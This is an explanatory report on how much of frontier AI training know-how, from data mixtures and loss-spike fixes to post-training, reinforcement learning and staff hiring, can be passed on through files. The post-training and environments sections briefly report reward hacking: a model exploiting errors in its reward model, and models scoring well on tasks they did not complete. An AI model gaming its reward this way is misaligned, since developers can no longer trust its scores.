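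The order of the training text also matters. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises its users to draw every batch from the same fixed mixture, because a model trained on one source after another forgets the earlier ones. Developers do deliberately change the mixture between stages. The largest Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then went through a "midtraining" stage on much smaller sets of 100 billion tokens, rich in maths, code and worked answers. Its developers chose that material by running short trials, which typically mixed a candidate source half and half with ordinary web pages. For maths alone, they tried 25 sources in 80 trials and kept five.

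Between the first and fifth versions of the midtraining mixture, the average maths score rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the coding score from 23.4 to 27.7. The finished 32-billion-weight model scored 39.7 on coding and 61.9 on maths, compared with 20.5 and 53.9 for its predecessor of the same size. Its score on general questions barely changed. The network design and most settings were nearly the same in both generations, so better data probably explains most of the gain.

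### How much of a recipe fits in a file

Nearly all of this is codified. Olmo 3's developers released the data, the filtering and deduplication programs, the quality classifier and the proportions. At four bytes a token, the main Olmo 3 dataset is 23.7 terabytes, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is about twelve times the size of a model with a trillion weights, but it still fits in a box of ordinary drives. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a newer and equally complete release, which includes a 16-billion-weight model, saved weights from every major stage, the settings, the data mixtures, the training code and the tests.

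*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict standard for such releases. It represents training as a diagram in which each point is a file and each arrow is a computation, running from the files it uses to the files it produces. Labels on each arrow can give the exact version of the program and the computing time it needs. A model counts as "fully open and sovereign" only if every file and arrow leading to its weights is public. An inspector could also use the diagram to check compliance with a transfer order, because any arrow without a program or point without a file marks something the company has not delivered.

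Lin and colleagues concede that the tracing has to stop somewhere, and they accept standard public datasets as starting points without tracing the crawling and cleaning that produced them. They also tested the idea by training search-ranking models from scratch, using public data and, for most of the work, at most a handful of processors. The results were competitive, though ranking search results is a much narrower task than those frontier models perform.

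Files this complete save a recipient a lot of money. Training the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes most of the research behind the recipe. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives a rule of thumb that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

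However, open developers write for outsiders, and a company that expects only its own staff to read its files has less reason to explain them. Olmo 3 is also much smaller than a frontier model. Its files are therefore better evidence of how much a developer can document than of how much a frontier company has documented.

### Rejected options, reasons and misleading trials

Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training at the AI company Hugging Face, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Hugging Face has since written many of them down in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3 that includes dead ends and breakdowns. The omitted knowledge was therefore mostly unwritten, and one company could record a good deal of it once it decided to.

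It is easier to record which options a team rejected than why it rejected them. *Olmo 3* reports that four of the five parts of one synthetic dataset did worse than ordinary web text, so the next team need not test them. The Marin project, which began at Stanford, shares its experiments, training logs, code and data, an approach that Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call an "open lab". But one entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, on the learning rate (LR), reads: "Cosine is best. High LR is important. WSD isn't terrible." A "cosine" schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve towards a fixed end date, while a "WSD" schedule holds it steady and then drops it.

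Marin nevertheless used a WSD-style schedule for its 32-billion-parameter model. This was probably because a steady learning rate lets a team keep training without fixing an end date, and Marin had started its earlier 8-billion-parameter run without knowing the best recipe. A recipient with only the list of conclusions might have mistaken the schedule for an error, replaced it, and lost that flexibility.

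Sometimes even the developers don't know why a data choice helped or failed, so they can't record the reason. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an earlier Allen Institute model, reports no consistent gain from adding Reddit posts and a collection of instructions called FLAN to the training data, and gives no strong intuition for why. A record that Reddit and FLAN don't help would have been accurate, but it would have misled the Olmo 3 developers. They rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions and gained three points on a general knowledge test in midtraining trials. FLAN also helped at that stage.

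Small trials can also mislead. The mixture of web topics that performed best in Olmo 3's pretraining trials did not help when the developers tried it in midtraining, so they dropped it there. Hugging Face warns that high-quality papers from arXiv, a large archive of scientific research, can make small models worse. Small equipment tests can mislead too, since a storage bottleneck can appear on 60 machines after tests on two to four showed no problem.

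Trials that work well leave little to intuition. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that before training a 129-billion-weight model, the team published a forecast that its final average error in predicting text would be 2.252. The actual error was slightly lower. A recipient with the same forecasting method would know early whether its own run was falling behind. But two models with the same average error can differ a good deal at maths or programming.

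The files may also not match what happened. Near the end of training, an early version of Marin's 32-billion-weight model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. Marin traced this to a file of test questions accidentally included in the training data. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these copies lacked the standard test's calculation tags, and the tags then lowered the model's score.

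The team had already changed its code to exclude that file, but the computer cluster still held a copy of the dataset made by the old code. A recipient who read only the latest code would have concluded that the data were clean. An order for a data recipe should therefore cover the exact data the model was trained on, as well as the program meant to produce them. Even the Allen Institute's published mixtures are reconstructions of the data its models were trained on.

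### Data that the recipient may not use

A recipient can have a copy of a dataset without having the right to train on it, and Olmo 3's developers faced this problem without any government order. In their trials, SwallowMath, a public dataset made by having Meta's Llama models rewrite maths pages, raised scores by 16 points on one maths test and 24.5 on another, but it carried extra licence restrictions because it came from Llama. The developers gave SwallowMath's published prompt to Qwen3, a more freely licensed model, and had it rewrite the same kind of pages. Their version raised the same scores by 18.5 and 27.4 points.

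A similar attempt with programming data went less well. In trials with 5 billion tokens of each, the original data raised a coding score by 10.3 points and the remake by only 5. When the developers used 12.5 billion tokens of the remake, the score rose by 13.5 points.

A recipe can therefore partly replace data that the recipient is not allowed to use, as long as the underlying text is public. It helps less with publishers' or customers' text, which the recipient would have to license for itself or leave out, and leaving it out would change the mixture. Olmo 3's developers adjusted for such changes with little compute by treating the existing mixture as a single block and running new small trials only on the parts that had changed. A recipient with their software could do the same instead of restarting its search for a good mixture.

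### When the error suddenly rises

Engineers watch a model's error, or loss, throughout training. It should fall quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it jumps, which they call a loss spike. The model may recover within minutes or keep getting worse until the run is useless.

In 2022 Meta published its logbook for OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 processors, and the entries show how much of the work engineers did by hand. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and staff replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss rose out of control, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the weights, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They learned from experience to choose copies saved before a particular numerical warning sign appeared. A recipient could learn that method from the logbook, but the engineers were also deciding, often under pressure,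 which of several remedies to try next.

Such decisions still rest partly on experience. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a guide for engineers, compares reading a loss curve to reading a heartbeat. It collects examples of past spikes, but describes its explanations as mostly educated guesses.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is the best recent record of how a team deals with loss spikes. The loss spiked often during the first 70,000 steps but kept recovering. Marin recounts that when the team shared its loss curve publicly, some people replied that the run was doomed, while trusted advisers said privately that it was probably fine.

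The team tried several standard remedies. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient *g*, which sets the direction and size of the change to the weights. If its size ‖*g*‖ goes above a limit *c*, the program shrinks it:

*g* → *c* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

Marin lowered the limit on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly its normal value. It then added a second limit, on the change to the weights, and a rule that skipped abnormally large changes. Luca Soldaini personally suggested that rule, although the Olmo software already contained a version of it. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. Somebody accidentally switched off the second limit for a few thousand steps.

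At about 80,000 steps the loss jumped and did not return to its old level. The team rebuilt the records kept by the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights, but the spikes came back. The team then switched to a different optimizer, Muon, which worked well for a while before failing.

Marin fixed the loss spikes with a small change to the network called QK-Norm. A language model calculates how much each earlier word matters to the current one by multiplying two lists of numbers, a "query" and a "key". If these numbers grow too large during training, the results become extreme and the model can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales both lists before the multiplication. After Marin added it and continued training from the existing weights, the loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again.

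The Marin team knew about QK-Norm, which was already public, but had not judged that this run needed it. Its 8-billion-weight model had trained smoothly without QK-Norm, as had trial runs at 22 and 70 billion weights, and Meta seemed to have trained larger models without it. A recipient with every file from those earlier runs would have had good reason to make the same mistake. The team has since written down what it learned, so anyone who reads its account can now avoid the mistake.

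### One bug, from symptom to cause

Marin found another fault near the end of the same run and traced it by working backwards from the loss curve. At around step 190,000 of 192,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on separate text that the model never trained on did not move. The model had evidently not got worse, so the change had to be in the training text.

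Engineers normally see this pattern when they change the data mixture, but nobody had changed it. The order of the text was the remaining suspect. Training programs shuffle their data so that each batch resembles the whole collection. Marin's program did this with a formula. For a dataset of *N* blocks, it read the block numbered

*p*(*x*) = (*a*·*x* + *b*) mod *N*

at position *x*. As long as *a* and *N* share no common factor, the formula reaches every block exactly once. It is also quick, and it needs no stored list of the order.

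Problems arise when *a* is very small or very large. Suppose there are a million blocks, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0. The program reads blocks 0, 3, 6 and so on, so its first thousand blocks all come from the first three thousand in the file. If neighbouring blocks came from the same websites, the model trains on a long stretch of similar text.

The team already suspected its shuffle, and the shift in the loss strengthened that suspicion. It went back to step 160,000, switched to a more thorough method called a Feistel shuffle, and repeated the last 32,000 steps. The shift did not reappear, and the loss on separate text improved. The team had also replaced the contaminated maths data, so the repeat did not isolate the effect of the new shuffle. It required processing more than a trillion tokens again, a sixth of the finished model's total.

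An inspector checking the files would not have found this fault, because the shuffling code was present and worked as intended. The team found it because they knew what a change of data usually looks like on a graph, and had a rough idea of where to look when that pattern appeared and nobody had changed the data. Now that Marin has published the diagnosis, another team can simply use the better shuffle.

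### Errors that don't show in the loss

Some faults don't show up in the training loss. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on about a trillion tokens when it found a bug serious enough to restart the training. The loss had fallen as expected, but the model was scoring worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The bug was in the software that splits each layer of the model among several processors. Every processor had started from the same random numbers, so parts of the model that should have differed began as copies of each other.

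The engineers noticed because they had records of an earlier model to compare with. A recipient with only the final model and its logs could not have made that comparison. An order should therefore cover the test scores of earlier models at regular points during training. These scores take up almost no storage space.

A faulty processor also sometimes returns an incorrect number without reporting an error. Engineers can catch this by running the same calculation on two machines and comparing the answers, but doing so for every calculation would double the computing required. They therefore have to decide when a strange result is worth checking.

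### An interruption every three hours

Most hardware faults are easier to notice, because the run stops. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 processors. There are 1,296 hours in 54 days, so the run stopped about once every

1,296 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

That is still only one interruption per processor in nearly six years of work, but 100,000 processors failing at that rate would interrupt a run about every half hour.

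After an interruption, the program goes back to its last saved copy of the weights and repeats everything since. If interruptions come at random and *m* is the average time between them, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is

exp(−*t*/*m*)

At Llama 3's scale, a training run has about a 72 per cent chance of going an hour without interruption. With 100,000 processors, the chance is about 14 per cent, so a run that saved its work once an hour would rarely reach the next save.

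Saving more often takes time too. Engineers have had a formula for the best compromise since 1974, when John Young published it. If each save takes *s* minutes, and *m* is now in minutes, the best gap between saves is approximately

√(2·*s*·*m*)

If a save takes one minute, the gap between saves should be about 19 minutes at Llama 3's scale and 8 minutes with 100,000 processors. Saving and repeating lost work would then take up about a tenth of training time in the first case and a quarter in the second. Developers reduce this loss by saving while training continues, as the Olmo 3 software does.

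A recipient could learn all of this from documents and obtain the software to carry it out. Meta's experience suggests that the work quickly became routine. Only three of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run needed significant manual work, compared with at least 35 manual restarts for OPT-175B two years earlier. Per processor, that is nearly 200 times fewer. Meta may have counted the two differently, and it had newer hardware for Llama 3, but such a large drop is hard to explain without better software.

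### What software does and what engineers decide

| Problem | What software can now do | What engineers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A processor or machine stops | Restart from the last save on a spare machine | Whether repeated failures have a common cause |
| A step is abnormally large | Shrink it or skip it | Whether the spikes are harmless or will get worse |
| A batch of data looks suspicious | Reproduce exactly the same batch | Whether the data, their order or the model is at fault |
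| The data mixture needs choosing | Predict the best one from small trials | Whether the trials resemble the final run |
| Test scores are lower than expected | Compare them with an earlier model's | Where to look, and whether to start again |

Software handles most of the frequent problems. The decisions in the last column come up less often, but a wrong one can do far more harm because it may waste weeks on thousands of processors. These decisions also depend on having seen other runs. Hugging Face advises teams to train a new model every two or three months, because people learn this work by doing it. A recipient that trained one model a year would build its absorptive capacity slowly, no matter what files it had.

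Few people need this experience. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a single researcher, with some guidance from PhD students, kept Marin's 32-billion-weight run going in the summer of 2025. By comparison, TSMC thought it had to move roughly a thousand people to Arizona. AI agents can now watch over training runs, which could reduce the number of people needed further. But the Hugging Face estimate covers only the main pretraining work, using methods that other people have already developed, and Marin relied on Google's processors and software, which gave it little trouble.

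Some recent runs have avoided loss spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that three models, the largest with 400 billion weights, all finished training without one. The largest was trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Marin's. Its developers also used Muon, the optimizer that had failed when Marin switched to it halfway through a run. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had already reported similarly stable training for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

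These runs are good evidence that a craft can become routine, as laser building did once companies began selling finished lasers. Developers have built remedies into the model's design, so nobody needs to apply them by hand during training. However, developers are more likely to advertise a smooth run than a rough one, and a smooth final run may have followed many trials. Trinity's developers also introduced a new method for balancing the work among parts of the largest model. A recipient would probably get the same stability by copying the whole design, but might not if it changed the design.

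### Code that other people can use

Once a method exists as working code, a recipient can run it before fully understanding it. *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences* (Kang, 2024) studied whether this helps machine-learning research spread. It compared about 20,000 papers that had code on GitHub, a software-sharing website, with papers on similar topics that did not. After their code first appeared, the papers with code gained about 20 per cent more citations a month than the others.

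The timing suggests that the code itself made a difference, although authors who publish code may also promote their work harder when they release it. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone got the method to work. The effect is modest, so most of a paper's influence evidently doesn't depend on its code, perhaps because experienced researchers can often write their own version from the description.

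Kang also found that papers gained more citations when their code used a framework that was becoming popular. Frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, are shared software that researchers use to build their programs. Code is easier to use when the reader already knows the framework, can find help with it and has other tools that work with it. Large AI companies often write their training software for their own clusters, in frameworks that few outsiders have used. A recipient could have all of that code and still spend months learning to run it or rewriting it for its own machines. A government could shorten that work by ordering the company to deliver a small version that runs on ordinary hardware, along with test results that the recipient should be able to reproduce.

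## Post-training methods and the judgement behind them

Post-training can take much less computing power than pretraining. DeepSeek reported that the computing for R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, cost $294,000. That is about a twentieth of what it reported for the final training run of V3, the model R1 started from. But post-training involves more decisions about what the finished model should do, and developers can't make those decisions from a loss curve.

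### Examples, preferences and checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek went through the usual stages of post-training. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error alone. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed Chinese with English.

The company therefore began training R1 itself on supervised examples, which are prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to predict these responses just as it learned to predict web text. Staff sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some in a natural conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

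DeepSeek decided that good reasoning should be written in the first person because users tend to find it more engaging, though it acknowledged that this might make them trust the model more than they should. A recipient of the training examples would get the same style but would have to make new examples to change it.

Preference training deals with tasks such as creative writing, which have no single right answer. People or other models rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the usual method, if the reward model gives two responses the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability

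1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

A two-point lead means a probability of about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the main model to produce responses that score highly.

The reward model only approximates what people like, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. When DeepSeek trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming-contest problems got worse. For tasks without a reliable reward, the company limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. A developer deciding when to stop can't trust a rising reward alone and needs a separate test to check it against.

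For maths and programming, developers can have a program check the answers instead. DeepSeek's method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore have to choose problems that suit the model's ability, which changes as it learns.

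DeepSeek alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning, and tested the model after each stage. The tests included AIME, an American school mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions; and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses.

| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
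| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | A few thousand examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did better than R1 on the science questions but far worse on judges' preferences. DeepSeek published both models but presented R1 as the finished one, a choice that depended on what it thought users wanted. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, although a trial on a smaller model suggested that this slightly lowered coding scores.

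### Reproducing DeepSeek's result

The closest AI parallel to the laser study began with the first version of DeepSeek's paper, in January 2025. DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller public model, which then scored 47 on AIME 2024. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong started from the same model and used GRPO, but their first attempt scored only 30 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). They suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, since other groups had run into similar trouble.

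They then added five fixes, one after another.

| Fix | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore answers that ran out of space | 36 | 6 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace problems that teach nothing | 50 | 8 |

The first fix dealt with a misleading reward that penalised any answer that reached the length limit, even if the reasoning so far was sound. The third fix replaced that sudden penalty with one that grew over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

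The second fix raised the limit, from 20 to 28 per cent, on how much the training could increase a token's probability. Under the usual 20 per cent limit, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one of 0.9 can rise almost to 1. Unusual lines of reasoning therefore had little chance to develop, and the model's answers to some problems became nearly identical. The higher limit kept the answers more varied.

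GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a long answer counted for less. As a result, long stretches of gibberish were barely penalized until the fourth fix gave all tokens equal weight. The last fix replaced problems the model always or never solved with ones it sometimes solved.

The final model scored 50 on AIME 2024, three points more than DeepSeek's, after half as many training steps. The gain from each fix depends partly on the order in which the researchers added them. The test has only 30 problems, so a gain of one or two points means little, even though the researchers averaged 32 attempts at each problem. They also built a set of 17,000 training problems, rewritten so that every answer was a whole number that a program could check easily.

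Their experience supports the view that published accounts leave out important details, but these details were easy to write down. In the first version of its paper, DeepSeek mentioned the limit on probability changes without giving its value. In the revised version, it called the value crucial and gave it as 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a probability grow elevenfold. But it didn't give the value for the Qwen experiment, so readers can't tell how much of the 17-point gap is due to this setting.

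Unlike the laser builders, the DAPO researchers succeeded without any reported help from the original team, and they published their result less than two months after DeepSeek's paper. They had the advantage of seeing whether each change helped, because even a faulty training run produced a score, while a faulty laser usually produced no beam.

They then published their algorithm, code, settings and data. Another team later ran the method but had to adapt the last fix. Its software gave each group of processors a fixed share of the problems, so a group that had to replace many of its problems would have delayed the others. The team instead used larger batches and dropped the problems that provided no training signal, without replacing them.

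### Turning craft into measured rules

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the methodology for scaling reinforcement learning "remains more art than science". They used more than 400,000 processor-hours to make the process more predictable. DeepSeek reported using 147,000, on older chips, to post-train R1, so this research took more computing than post-training a leading model.

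The researchers trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They found that the share it solved, *R*, followed a curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *C* is the computing used so far, and *A* is the ceiling the method approaches. *C*ₘ is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

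For the basic version of the ScaleRL recipe, *A* was 0.610, *C*ₘ was 2,542 hours and *B* was 1.92. The model had therefore made 90 per cent of its possible gain after 8,000 hours and 97 per cent after 16,000. A version with larger batches had a higher ceiling of 0.645 but had made only 37 per cent of its possible gain after 8,000 hours. Anyone who compared the scores at that point would have chosen the method with the lower ceiling. Fitting the curves can prevent this mistake. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

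The processors that generated answers and those that updated the weights used different software, and rounding made their calculated probabilities differ slightly. Using more digits in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues learned this fix from a published report by the Chinese company MiniMax. When they removed it from their full set of methods, the 8-billion-weight model performed about as well, but the fix still helped a larger model. A recipient that tested only the smaller model might have dropped it.

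The study also quantified a warning sign, finding that training usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of answers were cut off at the length limit. But one of the training methods it tested sometimes failed midway for reasons the researchers could not identify.

A successor study, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asks how to divide a fixed budget. The number of answers a model generates during training is

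*C* = *P* × *n* × *M*

where *P* is the number of problems in each batch, *n* the attempts at each problem and *M* the number of updates to the weights. After about 120,000 processor-hours of experiments on three public models, they found that the best *n* rises with the budget and then levels off. In one set of runs, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried up to 2,048. They also found that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large needs a rate about 2.8 times as high.

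Two common methods for stabilizing training helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones. The best value of *n* also varied with the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. A recipient could therefore copy the procedure but would have to repeat some of the measurements on its own model.

The rules cover only part of what a developer has to decide. *Learning from Less* (2026) points out that work of this kind has focused more on computing power than on the choice and difficulty of the problems. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), such work also takes the starting model as given. Khatri and colleagues mostly studied maths, with some programming, and left for future work the study of agents that carry out long tasks.

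Even the choice of score can determine whether researchers find a rule that predicts results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained game-playing agents and predicted results at up to a hundred times the computing power. The predictions were much more accurate with Elo ratings, which rank players by relative strength, than with average game scores.

### Practice tasks for sale

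To train an agent that books travel or repairs software, developers use training environments, which combine a simulated workplace, a set of tasks and a way to score the results. An environment is an artefact that a recipient can copy and often buy.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies that sell reinforcement learning environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A working copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds, which implies it spent at least several million dollars. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy to train later models.

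Figures for Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning (RL) environments vary widely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected three to five times as much in 2026. The first figure is a plan under discussion and the second is an investor's estimate for two types of environment, so neither establishes the size of the whole market.

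Developers can build some coding environments automatically. In a public project that Kourabi and Patel describe, software drew tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to programs on GitHub. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. Fewer than one in twenty, 21,336 tasks, passed this and earlier filters. For work such as accounting or medicine, developers hire experts to design the tasks and write the marking rules.

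A government might therefore not need an order to get good environments, because it could buy them or hire the same kinds of experts. However, most sellers supply AI developers under exclusive contracts, which raise the same problem as licensed training data. The recipient would also have to decide which tasks its model needs, and notice when the model scores well on a task without completing it.

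### Giving a model a character

Character training shapes a model's tone, apparent values and behaviour in situations that its developers did not foresee. Some companies publish long descriptions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, of how their models should behave, but say much less about the training that produces the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that very little is public about how frontier companies carry out character training. He considers methods for making models behave safely the most important area in which employees know more than outsiders.

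Researchers outside those companies have reproduced the basic technique. In November 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues released an open method that starts from a written description of a character. The model learns from examples that fit the description and from its own reflections on it. The researchers gave three public models 11 characters, including a humorous one and a malevolent one. These characters held up better against attempts to break them than characters created by instructions alone, and the training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

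This shows that a small team can give a model a recognisable character from a written description, but not that the team could match a particular commercial assistant, whose character has to stay consistent over long conversations and alongside training for difficult tasks. Developers also can't check character against an answer key, so they have to read many conversations and judge whether the model is, for example, being kind or merely flattering the user.

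### Who decides what goes into a release

A team makes the last decisions in post-training. Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI, ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Interconnects reports that its team of more than 20 people evaluated about 1,000 saved models. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental training runs. About 80 per cent of the experiments used the smallest model, and only a handful used the largest.

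A recipient could get the scores of all 1,000 models in one spreadsheet but could not tell from them why the team preferred one model to another that did slightly better on a different test. Tülu 3 had about ten target tests, while frontier companies have hundreds, so their teams face many more of these trade-offs.

Interconnects draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies. It recommends keeping the core team small, letting information flow up from the people who train the models, and expecting some runs to fail. Teams do badly when managers insist on a technical choice that experiments don't support, or when every group demands that its work go into the release. This is one observer's advice and not a controlled study, but it identifies a limit on transferring files, since a recipient could have all the holder's code and still let the wrong people decide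 what goes into a release.

DeepSeek's revised paper credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the larger limit on probability changes, and names Gou, Daya Guo and Ruoyu Zhang as overseeing the final training phase. These credits are more useful than an organisation chart, which would help only a little because it shows who manages whom but not whose doubts can stop a release. An order could require a similar list of who did what, together with a record of each version the company considered for release, who chose among them and why. The recipient would then know whom to question or try to hire.

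Even a well-placed employee knows only part of this. Shlegeris guesses that working in a technical role closes more than half the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, so any one recruit would still not know a good deal. Colleagues also learn from experience whose warnings to take seriously. A recipient could copy the holder's rules for approving a release, but its staff would need to work together for some time before they knew this about one another.

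### What survives on paper

The table ranks the parts of post-training by how well they survive in files, starting with the best.

| Part | What files can preserve | What the recipient still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples and training environments | Almost everything | Rights to use them, and new ones as the model improves |
| Reinforcement learning method | Everything, if the holder records each detail | Changes to suit its own software |
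| Rules for using computing power | The procedure and past measurements | New measurements on its own model |
| Character training | The description, the examples and the training code | A sense of whether the character is right |
| Recognising false scores | Known warning signs | Suspicion when a new one appears |
| Choosing what to release | Past candidates, scores and reasons | People who can weigh the results and trust one another |

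Character training is the least certain case, because frontier companies may have written down much more about it than they have published. If they have, a disclosure order would obtain most of that knowledge.

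## Hired staff, copied outputs and AI agents as carriers of know-how

AI companies already learn from one another without any government order, by hiring one another's staff and training on the outputs of one another's models. Their models also now do some of the research. If a capable recipient could pick up most of the missing know-how in these ways within a few months, a developer that refused to teach could delay the recipient by only about that long.

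### What a researcher costs

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large. That summer the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million.

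Prices like these suggest that researchers' knowledge is scarce and hard to get without hiring them. But Meta was probably paying Deitke mainly for his future work, because much of his best-known work was already available for free. He had led the development of Molmo at the Allen Institute for AI, which released the model's weights and training data.

Large computing budgets explain how one person can be worth so much. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher's decisions make that computing one per cent more productive, the researcher adds $100 million a year without bringing any secrets. A company may also pay to weaken a rival, or because another bidder has pushed up the price. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.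 Secrets can't explain why companies also compete for researchers straight out of university, who have no competitor's secrets to sell.

Some hiring is probably meant to obtain secrets. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes laboratories recruiting key members of rival teams who might know the "secret sauce" behind a particular capability, and concludes that this spreads knowledge slowly and at high cost. To separate what companies pay for secrets from what they pay for ability, an economist could compare offers made to equally accomplished researchers who work at secretive and open laboratories, but companies rarely disclose the necessary pay data.

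Meta's results are more informative than the prices it paid for staff. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, and over that summer it recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The leading models had reached that level only about two months earlier. Meta got close to the frontier in about nine months without any rival's files or consent, although it already had ample computing power and experienced staff and might have recovered without the new hires.

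### What the lawsuits say was taken

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that another engineer had copied xAI's source code and that a former finance executive had brought OpenAI knowledge of how xAI built data centres so quickly. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it.

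Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators in April 2026 that Linwei Ding had become the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act that January (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Ding had taken large volumes of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.

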